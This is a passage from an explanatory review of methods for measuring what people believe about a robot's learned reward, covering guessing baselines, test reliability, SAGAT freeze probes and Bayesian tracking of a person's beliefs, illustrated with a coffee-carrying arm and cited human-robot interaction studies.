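Participants in the 2024 experiments could see the heat map while they answered, so anyone who read it correctly could copy the order of the regions. A more distorted map would lead even a perfect reader to more wrong answers. The correlation of −0.97 therefore partly reflects how distorted the maps were. It shows that people can read the maps, but is little evidence of what they would remember about the reward once the maps were gone.

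Direct explanations have a similar advantage in the 2022 comparison. People who have just seen the weights can do well on a feature test by repeating them, as with the reward bars in Septon and colleagues' study. The best demonstration test is more demanding because people have to apply the weights to a situation the explanation didn't cover.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) discuss this problem for several kinds of test in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the tests using an invented grid world in which a trained soldier protects a farmer from skeletons, but they don't report an experiment.

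| Question to the participant | Advantage | Drawback | Explanation that gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do next? | Easy to check | May be easy to guess, and says little about long tasks | One that names the next action |
| Which of these goals does it have? | Easy to score, and works across many situations | Researchers must train an agent for each of several goals | One that describes the goal |
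| What is it trying to do over the next few steps? | Informative about long tasks | No agreed definition of a sub-goal | One that names the sub-goal |
| What would have to change for it to act differently? | Easy to check in any environment | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing | One that describes such a change |

The last question would work well for Ana. Suppose the arm has just taken the straight line past the laptop, and a researcher asks her what would make it take the detour. She might suggest moving the laptop even closer to the route. This would change nothing, because the arm gives the laptop no weight, but making the straight route longer would eventually make the arm take the detour. The researcher can spot her mistake without either of them mentioning weights, and can check her answer by moving the laptop and running the arm again.

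Gyevnar and Towers want studies to measure an explanation's ability to change what people do, which they call actionability. They therefore also suggest scoring how well a person and an agent work together, for example by how much the farmer harvests or how often the farmer and the soldier get in each other's way. Such scores come close to what matters in practice, but a team can succeed without any explanation. To show that the explanation helped, a study must also find that a similar team without it did worse.

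They also argue that researchers rely too much on people's ratings of their own understanding or confidence, which can depend on who answers and how the question is worded. They would still keep ratings, which are useful for finding out what people prefer. Using categories from an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues, they criticize research on explaining reinforcement learning for mostly evaluating fidelity and performance and neglecting tests with people.

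Papers differ on which measures they call "objective." Gyevnar and Towers use the word for measures of what human participants do. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for measures that need no human feedback, such as the reward an agent collects, and calls anything based on human feedback subjective. Ana's prediction of the arm's route would be objective by the first definition and subjective by the second. An evaluation described as objective may therefore have had no participants.

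### How well a person can do by guessing

In the color experiment, some people marked the best path even though their map gave them no useful information. Sanneman and colleagues think this is one reason scores on the best demonstration test were not significantly related to distortion. A score on this test means little unless we know what score people would get by guessing.

For Ana, the comparison is unflattering. A person who tossed a coin between paths A and B would average (1 + 0.78)/2, or 0.89, on the 2021 version of best demonstration, so Ana's 0.78 is worse than guessing. The correction for guessing from the section on predictions also works for this score:

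(0.78 − 0.89) / (1 − 0.89) = −1

Ben gets 1 and the coin-tosser averages 0. When there are many possible paths, a researcher can estimate the guessing score by generating random ones by computer. But on a grid, most people usually head towards the goal, so random paths that do the same are a fairer comparison.

People can also score above zero on a ranking test by guessing. Sanneman and colleagues scored rankings by dividing the number of comparisons that both rankings share by the number that appear in either. Under this formula, a random order of three features scores 0.4 on average. Ana shares two comparisons out of four and scores 0.5, only slightly above that average. Someone who can't tell which feature matters more, and honestly ranks them all equal, scores 0, so the formula rewards guessing. Kendall's tau is fairer in this respect because the guesser and the honest person both score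 0 on average.

Even with a known guessing score, one person's result may be luck. Suppose each question has four options, so a guesser has a 1 in 4 chance of getting it right. The probability of at least 3 correct answers out of 4 is

4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256, or about 5%

The first term covers the four ways to get exactly 3 right, and the second covers getting all 4 right. About five in 100 guessers would get at least 3 right and appear to understand the robot. With 16 questions, a guesser has only about a 3% chance of getting 8 or more right. A score of 8 out of 16 is therefore slightly stronger evidence of understanding than 3 out of 4.

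The long test is also more likely to identify people who know something. Suppose Ben would get 60% of such questions right in the long run. He has a 48% chance of passing the short test, which requires at least 3 out of 4, but an 86% chance of passing the long test, which requires at least 8 out of 16.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If the answers to all 16 depend on whether the arm's objective takes the laptop into account, a person who guesses that correctly will get nearly all of them right. Varying the features that decide the answer is therefore as important as adding questions.

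Studies that only compare groups need fewer questions per person, because luck tends to average out over many people. Participants in the 2024 experiments answered each understanding question once for each reward. This was enough to show that scores generally fell as distortion rose, but it would not reliably show whether a particular person was ready to teach a robot.

### Baselines, checks and repeated tests

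People's existing assumptions about a robot can also raise or lower their scores, so it helps to test them before they see it. Suppose two people each answer 10 of 16 questions correctly after seeing the arm. If one answered 9 correctly beforehand and the other 4, the first has probably learned very little from it, while the second has learned a good deal.

If Ana takes the baseline test after teaching the arm but before watching it perform, her answers show what she assumes it has learned. Comparing them with the answers she gives after watching it would show how much the arm's behavior changed her mind. A test before the lesson couldn't show this, because her belief depends on what she was trying to teach.

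The baseline test may itself affect people. For example, a question about the laptop can make Ana watch it more closely on the next carry. Researchers can measure this effect by giving a randomly chosen group only the final test and comparing its scores with those of people who took both. A third group could take the final test without seeing the robot, to show how well people score using common sense alone.

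Comprehension checks identify people who misunderstand the task. For example, a researcher could tell people an imaginary robot's weights and ask which of two paths it would prefer. Anyone who chooses wrongly either doesn't understand the question or can't do the calculation, so their later mistakes would be weak evidence of what they believe. A check for teachers should also confirm that they know they are describing what the robot has learned, not what they want it to do.

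Sanneman and colleagues took several precautions of this kind. People in pilot studies could find the best paths, so the planning itself was not too hard. Participants saw worked examples with correct answers before they started, and answered attention checks before and after the two scenarios. These checks can catch people who aren't reading, but they can miss people who read carefully and still misunderstand the question. The researchers excluded 6 of the 51 people in the grid experiment and 2 of the 47 in the color experiment for failed checks or incomplete answers. Exclusion rules are safest when researchers set them in advance and apply them equally to every group.

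Free responses need a further check, because the score also depends on the rater. One rater may take "it's careful" to mean that the cup stays upright, while another may take it to mean that the arm avoids the laptop. If two people rate the same descriptions without seeing each other's scores, the researcher can measure how often they agree and revise the rating guide if they often disagree.

A test is reliable if people whose beliefs haven't changed get about the same score each time. Psychologists express reliability as the correlation between two sets of scores for the same people. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability r changes when a test becomes k times as long, with questions of similar quality:

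new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As an illustration, if a single question has a reliability of 0.2, the combined score on four such questions has a reliability of 0.5, and on sixteen it is 0.8. We may therefore learn little about an individual from one demonstration.

Low reliability also makes different tests seem less related than they are. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a feature test and a policy test measured the same belief, and each had a reliability of 0.5, their scores would correlate at only 0.5. A researcher might then conclude that knowing the weights and predicting the behavior are separate abilities, when the tests were just too short. This is a reason to be cautious about the weaker loadings of the policy tests. Longer tests would show whether people find planning harder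 or the scores were just noisy.

Giving people the same questions twice would overstate reliability, because they may remember their answers. Using two sets of different but equally difficult questions avoids this. Lee and colleagues' measure, the share of possible beliefs that lead to the correct answer, could help match the sets' difficulty. The arm's weights have to stay fixed between the two tests, and Ana shouldn't watch any carries between them. If her score still rises from 9 to 11 out of 16, a two-point rise after she watches a few more carries is no evidence that she learned from them.

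## Freezing the task to ask what the robot is trying to do

Ana can take a long, reliable test while the arm is idle. While it is carrying coffee, she also has to keep track of what it is doing and may need to step in. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this knowledge "situation awareness." The idea first drew attention in aviation, as cockpits became more automated and pilots needed help following what the aircraft was doing.

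The most widely used definition of situation awareness, from the researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. At level 1, perceiving, a pilot notices that the altitude is falling. At level 2, comprehending, she understands that the plane is too low for this stage of the landing. At level 3, projecting, she foresees that it will come down short of the runway.

Endsley also devised a test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers run a simulation of the task, halt it at a random moment and blank the display. The person answers questions, called freeze probes, about the situation from memory, and then the task resumes. The researchers score the answers against a record of the true situation when the task stopped.

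### The three levels applied to a robot

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, adapted the levels of situation awareness to AI systems. At level 1, a person knows what the system did or is doing. At level 2, she knows why, and how the action relates to the system's goals. At level 3, she knows what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for it to act differently. The framework is mainly a guide to what explanations should contain, but Sanneman and Shah also suggest a SAGAT-like test of whether people have taken in the information.

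The framework places goals and rewards at level 2. An earlier framework by Chen and colleagues placed goals at level 1, so whether a level 1 score covers the objective depends on which framework a study follows.

Sanneman and Shah recommend choosing the questions with a procedure called goal-directed task analysis. A researcher lists a person's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, then the information each decision requires at all three levels. For Ana, who has to plan the next lesson, that information includes whether the arm gives the laptop any weight.

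Suppose Ana and Ben are watching on a monitor as the arm carries an object along the straight line. Halfway through, a researcher stops the arm, blanks the monitor and asks them one question per level.

| Level | Question | Scoring key | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which route is the arm taking? | The straight line, from the recorded path | The current action only |
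| Comprehending | Why this route and not the detour? | It is shorter, and distance from the laptop counts for nothing, from the learned weights | The part of the objective that decided this choice |
| Projecting | If the laptop were directly under this route on the next carry, which route would the arm take? | The same route, from running the planner on the altered scene | The objective, through the behavior it produces |

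Anyone who was watching can answer the first question, even with no idea what the arm values.

The second comes closest to the objective. Under the learned weights, the straight line beats the detour by 0.24, entirely because it is shorter. Ben's weights give the same advantage for the shorter path but subtract 0.07 for passing close to the laptop. So he would say that the shorter path outweighs the laptop, which is nearly right. The researcher needs to offer this as a separate option from the correct answer, or Ben's answer will be scored as fully correct.

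Ana's weights favor the detour by 0.22, so they can't explain what she has just seen. She has to change her mind or find another explanation, perhaps that the arm's camera missed the laptop. If the researcher offers that explanation as an option and Ana picks it, she probably still believes that the arm is trying to avoid laptops. But we can't tell from her answer what she thinks about uprightness, because it is the same on both routes.

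Level 3 questions vary in how much understanding of the robot's objective they require. Answering "Where will the cup be in two seconds?" requires only extending the line of movement. Even the question in the table can be answered correctly by a person who just expects the arm to repeat itself. A second question can identify this person. Suppose a pile of books makes the route past the laptop so winding that its short-path score falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Its reward drops to 0.62, below the detour's 0.66, so the arm switches to the detour. The person who expects repetition gets this question wrong. Ana gets it right but misses the question about moving the laptop, and Ben gets both right. These are behavior predictions like those in earlier tests, except that the researcher asks for them in the middle of a task.

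### Freezing a game of Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used SAGAT to test whether explanations help people follow what a simulated robot is doing in Minecraft. The robot gathered wood and stone and crafted tools while a human player built a house. It had no learned objective, because its designers wrote its policy by hand as small decision trees, in which a few yes-or-no questions lead to an action.

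The 48 participants watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. One episode had no explanation. Another included a short phrase describing what the robot was doing and its estimate of what the human was doing. The third showed the decision trees, with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the episode and asked three multiple-choice questions per level.

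| Level | Example of a question | Short phrase compared with no explanation | Decision trees compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2 | Does the robot use information about whether the human is crafting? | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | What will the robot do after its current action? | No significant gain reported | Better (p < 0.05) |

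Level 1 scores probably didn't change because participants could already see the game from both players' viewpoints. The trees nearly give away the level 2 answers, but SAGAT hides the display during the questions, so participants still had to remember the trees. The interruptions came at regular intervals, so participants could have learned to prepare for them, which random timing is meant to prevent. Comparing raw scores between levels would be misleading, because the level 2 questions were all true or false and most of the others offered four options.

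Strictly speaking, none of these questions could test people's understanding of an objective. The level 2 questions are about what information the robot's policy uses, which can differ from the features in its reward. One question, for example, was whether the robot takes into account that it has a pickaxe. A robot might check for a pickaxe because it needs one to mine stone, even if it gets no reward for owning one. The robot's decision tree also changed over five phases of the building work, so the correct answer could depend on when the task was frozen.

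Paleja and colleagues then had 30 people build the house with the robot, this time without freezes. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrases than with no explanation (p < 0.05), but the decision trees gave them no such benefit. The 17 faster players took longer when they had explanations (p < 0.05), perhaps because the reading distracted them. The researchers split the players this way after noticing two clusters in their times for building the house alone, so the difference between the groups needs confirmation.

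The explanation that produced the best awareness scores in the first experiment therefore did not speed up building in the second. But each experiment used different people, so nobody has both an awareness score and a building time, and the results can't show whether the people who understood the robot best also worked with it best. In other settings, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) is designed to examine awareness, workload and performance together in one simulator.

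### A car that learned its reward from drivers

The closest study to Ana's situation used a real self-driving car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2026) studied a planner that had learned its reward from 80 hours of expert driving through inverse reinforcement learning. Trajectories closer to what a human driver would do get a higher reward. The researchers changed the last part of the network so it first labels the situation with concepts such as "Close to cyclist" and then computes the reward from those labels alone. A screen in the car showed the labels as percentages.

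On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The screen suggested that the planner had falsely detected a stopped vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The driver was wrong about what the planner had detected but could still have been right about its objective.

The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the cyclist label stayed below 1%. The team later found that the planner received no information about cyclists and was choosing trajectories that would have hit the rider. A separate safety system had been applying the brakes. A driver who predicted that the car would stop would have been right at level 3, but wrong at level 2 if he thought the planner was responsible.

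Kenny and colleagues then showed replays of these events to 9 of the company's drivers and engineers and to 30 people recruited through Prolific. Before and after seeing the explanations, participants chose the reason for the car's behavior from a list and predicted what it would do if the scene changed. The explanations helped 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others choose better reasons. People who improved more at choosing reasons also tended to improve more at prediction (p = 0.02 for the experts and p < 0.001 for the others).

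The first result is weaker because people could almost read the reason from the on-screen labels. Predicting behavior in a changed scene takes more than repeating a label, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much people would have improved just by thinking about the question twice.

The researchers also used SAGAT in an online study where 100 people watched replays of drives on public roads in Las Vegas. Explanations improved situation awareness in surprising situations and did not reduce it in ordinary ones. The car was a physical robot with a learned reward, but the participants had neither taught it nor sat in it.

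Because the vehicle was a phantom, a researcher who wrote the answer key by looking at the road would mark "it detected a stopped vehicle" wrong, even though it correctly explains why the car stopped. The network often made such detection errors, and only 23% of the labels it assigned on test data were correct. The key for level 2 must therefore come from the robot's own records, although answers to a level 1 question about the surroundings must still be checked against the surroundings.

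### A proposal to count mistaken facts

Researchers usually score each answer to a freeze probe as right or wrong and total the scores. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing lists of facts instead. In the planned experiment, a person and a robot organize a dinner party, and each starts with facts that are correct but incomplete. They exchange missing facts in conversation, with a language model interpreting what the person says. After each task, the person answers SAGAT questions about the facts. The score is an edit distance, the number of facts that would have to change for two lists to match. The workshop paper gives no results.

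Such a score depends on how finely the researcher divides the objective into facts. For the coffee arm, the researcher might list three: the objective rewards an upright cup, rewards a short path, and ignores the laptop. Ana and Ben each get only the last one wrong, so both have an edit distance of 1. Adding a fourth fact, that a short path counts more than distance from the laptop, raises Ana's distance to 2 and leaves Ben's at 1.

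A larger problem is that the two distances Moorman and colleagues propose don't measure what a person believes about the robot. One compares the person's facts with the full set of true facts, and the other compares them with the robot's facts. Suppose Ana knows that a guest is allergic to nuts, and the robot lacks this fact. Her list matches the truth on this point and differs from the robot's by one fact, whether or not she realizes that the robot is missing it. To find out whether she does, a researcher would have to ask her which facts the robot has. The paper's mathematical definition of success does include the gap between what the person expects the robot to do and what it does, but neither distance measures that gap.

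The SAGAT questions in this plan also come at the end of each task, so the task is never frozen. That would avoid interrupting people, but it wouldn't measure what they believed partway through.

### Interruption, memory and the alternative of leaving the display on

Paleja and colleagues describe SAGAT as highly intrusive and cite earlier research in which interruptions distracted people, increased their stress and made failure more likely, so they measured awareness and teamwork in separate experiments. Freezing the task is also impractical with some physical robots, such as a car in traffic. The Las Vegas study avoided this problem by using replays, but people watching a replay don't have to drive and can give the car their full attention.

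Hiding the display also means that the test partly measures memory. A player who can check the chest whenever she likes has no reason to memorize how much wood is in it, and a wrong answer doesn't mean that she would have made a bad decision. This is less of a problem for questions about the objective. Ana's monitor shows the arm, the cup and the laptop, but not the weights, so blanking it removes little that would help her explain the arm's choice. It matters more if the screen also shows an explanation, such as a decision tree, because someone who answers wrongly may have understood the tree and then forgotten it.

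The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the display visible and times the answers. A person with good awareness should answer faster because she either knows the answer already or knows where to find it. This seems sensible for the question about which route the arm is taking. Ana can glance at the monitor, and a quick correct answer suggests that she was following the carry.

Response time is a poorer measure of beliefs about the objective. The answer isn't on the display, so a fast response can't mean that Ana knew where to look. She might immediately say that the arm avoids laptops, while Ben thinks for ten seconds and gives a better answer. Researchers would still have to score accuracy, and the times might mostly reflect how sure people felt or how busy they were. If the display includes an explanation stating the weights, a person can read out the answer.

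*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the two methods on their sensitivity, how well they predict performance, and the methodological objections to each. Sanneman and Shah, who prefer SAGAT, cite Endsley for the conclusion that SAGAT outperforms other measures in sensitivity, intrusiveness and bias. If so, the worry about interruption may be somewhat overstated, at least compared with the alternatives.

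Endsley invented SAGAT, so independent evidence is valuable. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, identified 38 tools for measuring awareness and found little evidence on how well most of them measure it. SAGAT had some of the most extensive evidence of validity, but it also raised concerns about usability. This is a reasonable case for using SAGAT to measure awareness, but it doesn't show that freeze probes accurately measure what a teacher believes about a robot's reward, since a method can work well for altitudes and traffic and less well for reward weights.

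### Passing states and standing beliefs

Freezing the task works well for questions about the arm's position, because the position changes from second to second and each stop has a new correct answer. Five questions about the route on five carries give five fairly separate pieces of evidence about whether Ana is paying attention. The arm's weights, however, stay the same until it learns something new, so if she says five times that the arm is trying to avoid the laptop, the researcher has probably counted one mistake five times.

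Adding the scores for the levels together can hide the mistake completely. Suppose Ana watches closely and gets all five level 1 questions right but all five level 2 questions wrong. Ben keeps looking at his phone, so he misses all five level 1 questions, which are about the route. He gets all five level 2 questions right because he can explain the arm's choice each time the researcher tells him what it was. Both score 5 out of 10. Ben is better placed to plan the arm's next lesson, though he may be the worse supervisor this afternoon.

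In her thesis, Sanneman uses SAFE-AI to work out what people need to know in their roles, and separately uses the four tests from the previous section to measure their beliefs about the reward. The two kinds of measurement overlap at levels 2 and 3, where a freeze probe can include questions about the reward or about behavior that follows from it. But a few questions each time the task stops are unlikely to cover every feature.

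Freeze probes may be most useful for measuring a person's belief about the objective when the robot is about to do something that belief rules out. If the researcher stops the arm just before the two routes divide, Ana will predict the detour. If the researcher stops it again beside the laptop, she has to explain why her prediction failed, and her explanation shows whether she has revised her belief about the weights or blamed the camera. If the researcher waits until the end of the carry to ask, she may have forgotten that she expected the detour.

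Random timing would often miss these moments. If a carry lasts 20 seconds and the routes divide after 2, only one random freeze in ten comes early enough to ask for the prediction. Always stopping at the same point would solve that, but Ana would soon learn when to expect a question, and probably what it would be about. As a compromise, the researcher can freeze the task where the answers are informative but choose at random which carries to interrupt. Including some carries with no laptop on the table and varying the questions also makes the freezes harder to anticipate.

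## Tracking beliefs while the robot is still learning

Stopping the arm during a carry can reveal what Ana believes about its weights at that moment. But the weights change over an afternoon of teaching, and her belief may change too, so a single test at the end records only the final weights and her final belief.

Suppose Ben gives the arm three more lessons about the laptop while Ana watches. This table uses illustrative numbers to show the weight the arm gives to distance from the laptop and what Ana and Ben each think that weight is.

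| | Arm's weight | Ana's belief | Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lessons | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After lesson 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| After lesson 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After lesson 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

On a test after lesson 3, Ana would get a perfect score and Ben would be slightly off. But Ana has believed the same thing all afternoon, and the arm only now matches it. Ben has kept up with the arm's progress, one lesson late. Averaged over the four rows, Ana's belief is off by 0.2 and Ben's by about 0.13. The earlier errors matter because a teacher plans each lesson using what she believes at the time.

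Researchers can follow a belief through a lesson by asking about it repeatedly or by inferring it from what the person does.

### Asking repeatedly

After their nine interviews, Hilpert and colleagues ran a questionnaire with 34 people from Prolific, who watched two simulated robots learn. One robot cleaned up dirt in a room full of vases and then headed for the exit. The other, an arm, pushed a box of medication across a table to a target. Participants watched three videos of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. After each video, they rated, as a percentage, how far the robot had learned its task.

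The ratings rose steadily for both robots. Participants at first thought the cleaning robot was learning faster, and later that the arm was. The robots' actual progress, measured by the reward they collected, followed the same pattern. So observers, as a group, seem to notice roughly when a robot improves. But Hilpert and colleagues don't report how closely the ratings matched the actual progress, or how accurate individual participants were. Even a high correlation would be weak evidence that observers track a robot's progress, because anyone who assumes that practice helps will give rising ratings. A robot that stalled or got worse halfway through would be a harder test.

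The ratings also measure beliefs about skill more than beliefs about an objective. The researchers described each robot's reward to participants beforehand, and that reward stayed fixed while the robot got better at earning it. The coffee arm's reward changes, which is probably harder to see than an improvement in skill.

After each video, participants also gave open answers (816 in total) on four themes taken from the interviews: the robot's goals (such as finding the exit), its knowledge (where the vases are), how it makes decisions (repeating moves that worked), and how it learns (trial and error). Remarks that the robot lacked knowledge had nearly disappeared by the last videos, so people's explanations changed along with their ratings. The interviews also support asking often, because people who watched short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched the whole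 training in longer videos, although each group had only four or five people.

Like the interviewee who credited an agent with a safety goal that its reward lacked, some questionnaire participants thought the arm was trying to place the medication safely for the patient. The arm's reward depended only on the box's distance from the target and whether the box was delivered. The mistake is understandable, because the arm had to handle the box carefully to earn its reward, since a box that fell off the table would not be delivered. But someone who thinks safety is one of the arm's goals would expect it to stay careful even when carelessness would not affect the delivery.

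*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) had ten people teach a physical Fetch arm, rather than only watch it, by choosing between pairs of trajectories. Each person answered two kinds of questions. The robot selected one kind only for how much it would learn from the answers, and the other kind also for how well the questions would show what it had learned so far.

In a sorting task, the arm had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or back. The researchers prevented it from learning the cup preference, so they knew in advance that a high rating for the cup would be wrong. After twelve questions, participants rated how well the arm had learned each preference, from 1 to 7. With the revealing questions, they recognized that it had learned the shelf and position preferences but not the cup preference. With the purely informative questions, they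 gave all three preferences middling ratings. A middling rating is hard to interpret because the participant may have thought the arm had half learned the preference, or may have had no idea.

A second task measured when people thought the arm was ready. Participants taught it to stack dishes by answering up to twelve questions, and could stop after any of them. The researchers compared when participants stopped with when the arm's regret under the participant's own preferences fell below 0.2, the point at which they counted it as ready. The arm usually reached that point after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six of the revealing questions, but answered all twelve of the purely informative ones.

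The stopping point therefore shows only how far a person's overall judgment that the robot is ready lags behind the robot's learning. It also depends on how cautious the person is, since someone who thinks the arm has probably learned may still answer a few more questions to be sure. One participant kept changing their preferences, so there was no fixed standard for calculating regret.

Asking people questions more often gives a more detailed record of their beliefs, but like a baseline test, the questions can also change those beliefs. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* deliberately uses this effect, because education research has found that taking tests helps people learn.

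Beliefs may also change between lessons. Narayan tested 39 people straight after they had learned about her simulated robots, and 30 of them returned 24 to 36 hours later to be tested again. On average, people who had explained their answers during training improved slightly by the second test, and the others got slightly worse. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a real one. If Ana continues teaching the next day, a quick test that morning would be more informative than her score from the night before.

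### Inferring a belief from actions

A robot could avoid interrupting Ana by inferring her belief from what she does. A robot's estimate of a person's mental model of it is called a second-order mental model. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, infer a person's belief about an agent with the same Bayesian reasoning that people use to infer the agent's goals.

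Suppose that before each carry, Ana can move her laptop out of the way or leave it where it is. The robot starts with a list of beliefs she might hold, in this case that the arm avoids laptops or that it ignores them, and assigns them equal probability.

Next, the robot works out how good each action would seem to Ana under each belief. Moving the laptop is a nuisance, with a value of −1. Leaving it has a value of 0 if she thinks the arm avoids laptops, and −3 if she thinks the arm ignores them and might spill coffee on hers. The robot then converts these values into probabilities with a softmax, the noisy-choice rule mentioned earlier:

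P(action | belief) = e^(value of that action) / (sum of e^(value) over all the actions)

| Ana's belief | Value of leaving it | Value of moving it | Probability of leaving it | Probability of moving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm avoids laptops | 0 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The arm ignores laptops | −3 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Finally, the robot watches what Ana does and applies Bayes' rule. If she leaves the laptop, the probability that she thinks the arm avoids laptops rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. If she leaves it again before the next carry, the probability rises to 97%.

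Brooks and Szafir tested this method in an online game, using data from 92 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, after setting the values with data from ten others. Each person moved a circle across a grid to a goal without colliding with a virtual agent in the middle. The agent stayed still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place, or chased the player. The researchers told players which kind of agent they would face, let them practice, and required them to correctly answer a question about its next move before they began. This way, the researchers knew what each player believed and could check the method's estimates against it.

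The method identified the right belief from a player's moves 45.2% of the time, against 25% by chance. The right belief was among its top two guesses 78.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. In most of its mistakes, it confused agents that call for similar caution. It mixed up the stationary agent with the one heading for a fixed place, since players could safely pass close to either, and the random agent with the chasing one. Ana's actions would be similarly ambiguous. Moving the laptop suggests she expects trouble, but she might think the arm ignores laptops or that its camera often misses them.

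The game was an easy test of the method. Every player had an accurate belief, so the results don't show how well the method works when an agent's behavior contradicts what a person expects. The method also assumes that a person's belief stays the same while she acts, which is reasonable during a short walk past an agent that the researchers have just described, but not during an afternoon of teaching a robot.

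### Updating the estimate as the person learns

If Ana's belief is changing, the robot also has to consider what she has seen. *Here's What I've Learned* includes a model of what people learn from a robot's questions. The model assumes that people expect a robot to ask about whatever it is unsure of, which is why a misplaced plate misled the user in the dish-stacking example. It also assumes that people consider only the last few questions. Simulated people who remembered only one question never became more accurate about what the robot had learned, but those who remembered three did. These simulated people followed the model exactly, however, so the result is weak evidence of how much real people remember.

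Brooks and Szafir call such estimates open-loop because they don't use the person's actions. If Ana was looking at her phone during a question, the robot would still assume she had learned from it.

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, use tests to correct the estimate of what a person believes. Their particle filter keeps a large set of possible beliefs about the robot's weights, called particles, and updates how likely each one is as evidence comes in. A demonstration raises the likelihood of beliefs under which the robot's path would have been the best one, while a wrong test answer does so for beliefs under which that answer would have been right.

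The table shows a simplified version with only three possible beliefs about the simulated delivery robot's mud penalty, which is actually equal to the penalty for three moves. Each time a belief conflicts with a piece of evidence, its weight falls to a fifth, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 100%. In the real method, the reduction depends on how badly the belief conflicts with the evidence.

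| Evidence | Mud is as bad as 1 move | 3 moves (correct) | 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The robot makes a two-move detour around mud | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| The robot crosses mud to avoid a four-move detour | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| The learner wrongly predicts a four-move detour | 9% | 45% | 45% |

After the two demonstrations, the estimate is that the learner probably knows the correct penalty. Her wrong prediction returns the estimate to where it was before the second demonstration, which suggests that she did not learn from that demonstration. The robot can then show her another example of the same trade-off. If new evidence conflicts with almost all the particles, the method resets them, since otherwise it might keep attributing to the person a belief she has clearly never had.

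Lee and colleagues compared three ways of teaching people about two simulated robots, with 68 Prolific participants in each group. The first group saw only demonstrations. The second also took tests and saw the correct path whenever they were wrong. The third received all of this, plus further demonstrations and tests, chosen with the running estimate, until they had corrected their mistakes. Everyone then predicted the robots' paths in new layouts. The average regret of these predictions was 0.42 in the first group, 0.29 in the second and 0.24 in the third. The third group's regret was 43% lower than the first's (p = 0.027), even though the median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. The second group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

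This suggests that testing people and responding to their mistakes improves teaching, but it is only indirect evidence that the estimates of their beliefs were accurate. The paper does not compare the estimates with what participants said the weights were. Besides using the estimate, the third group also got extra practice on whatever it had got wrong, which the second group did not. A direct check would be to ask people for their weights at several points and see whether the estimate had already moved in the same direction.

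The method also assumes that people learn by inferring a reward from demonstrations. Narayan's results partly support this. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and costs. The other ten mostly restated the task, described how confident or confused they were, copied earlier examples, or gave other kinds of explanation. A set of weights may describe these ten people's beliefs poorly.

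In Lee and colleagues' study, only the learner's belief changed, because the robots' weights were fixed. Tracking Ana's belief about the coffee arm would be harder, because evidence goes out of date as the arm learns. A carry she watched before the last lesson shows what the arm valued then, and she may not realize that this has changed. The robot could allow for this by making its estimate of her belief less certain after each lesson.

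### A wrong belief, a different preference or a slip

When Ana leaves her laptop beside the arm's path, the robot infers that she thinks the arm avoids laptops. That inference may be wrong if the laptop is old and she doesn't mind it getting wet. Leaving it there then has a value of 0 whatever she thinks the arm will do, so the robot can't learn anything about her belief from her action.

Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that she cares about the laptop and that she doesn't, whichever belief she holds. When she leaves the laptop in place, the probability that she thinks the arm avoids laptops rises to only 63%, instead of 86%. If she leaves it there before every carry, the probability approaches two-thirds but never exceeds it. The robot can't distinguish someone who trusts the arm from someone who doesn't care about the laptop and knows the arm ignores it by observing the same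 choice more times.

Brooks and Szafir estimated players' goals and beliefs together, but this did not clearly improve on a simpler method that estimated the goal and treated the agent as a stationary obstacle. Their game had only three possible goals, all places on the grid, whereas a teacher's preferences can vary in many more ways.

In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes avoid the ambiguity by assuming that people make bad moves because they misunderstand the reward, not because they reason badly. Their robot knows the true reward for a shared task and estimates which parts of it a person knows. For example, if she heads for a reward of 10 when she could have had 100, she probably doesn't know about the 100. The robot works out how a person would act for every combination of known and unknown parts,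 then looks for the combination that best fits what she does. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, from 8 with three parts to more than a million with twenty.

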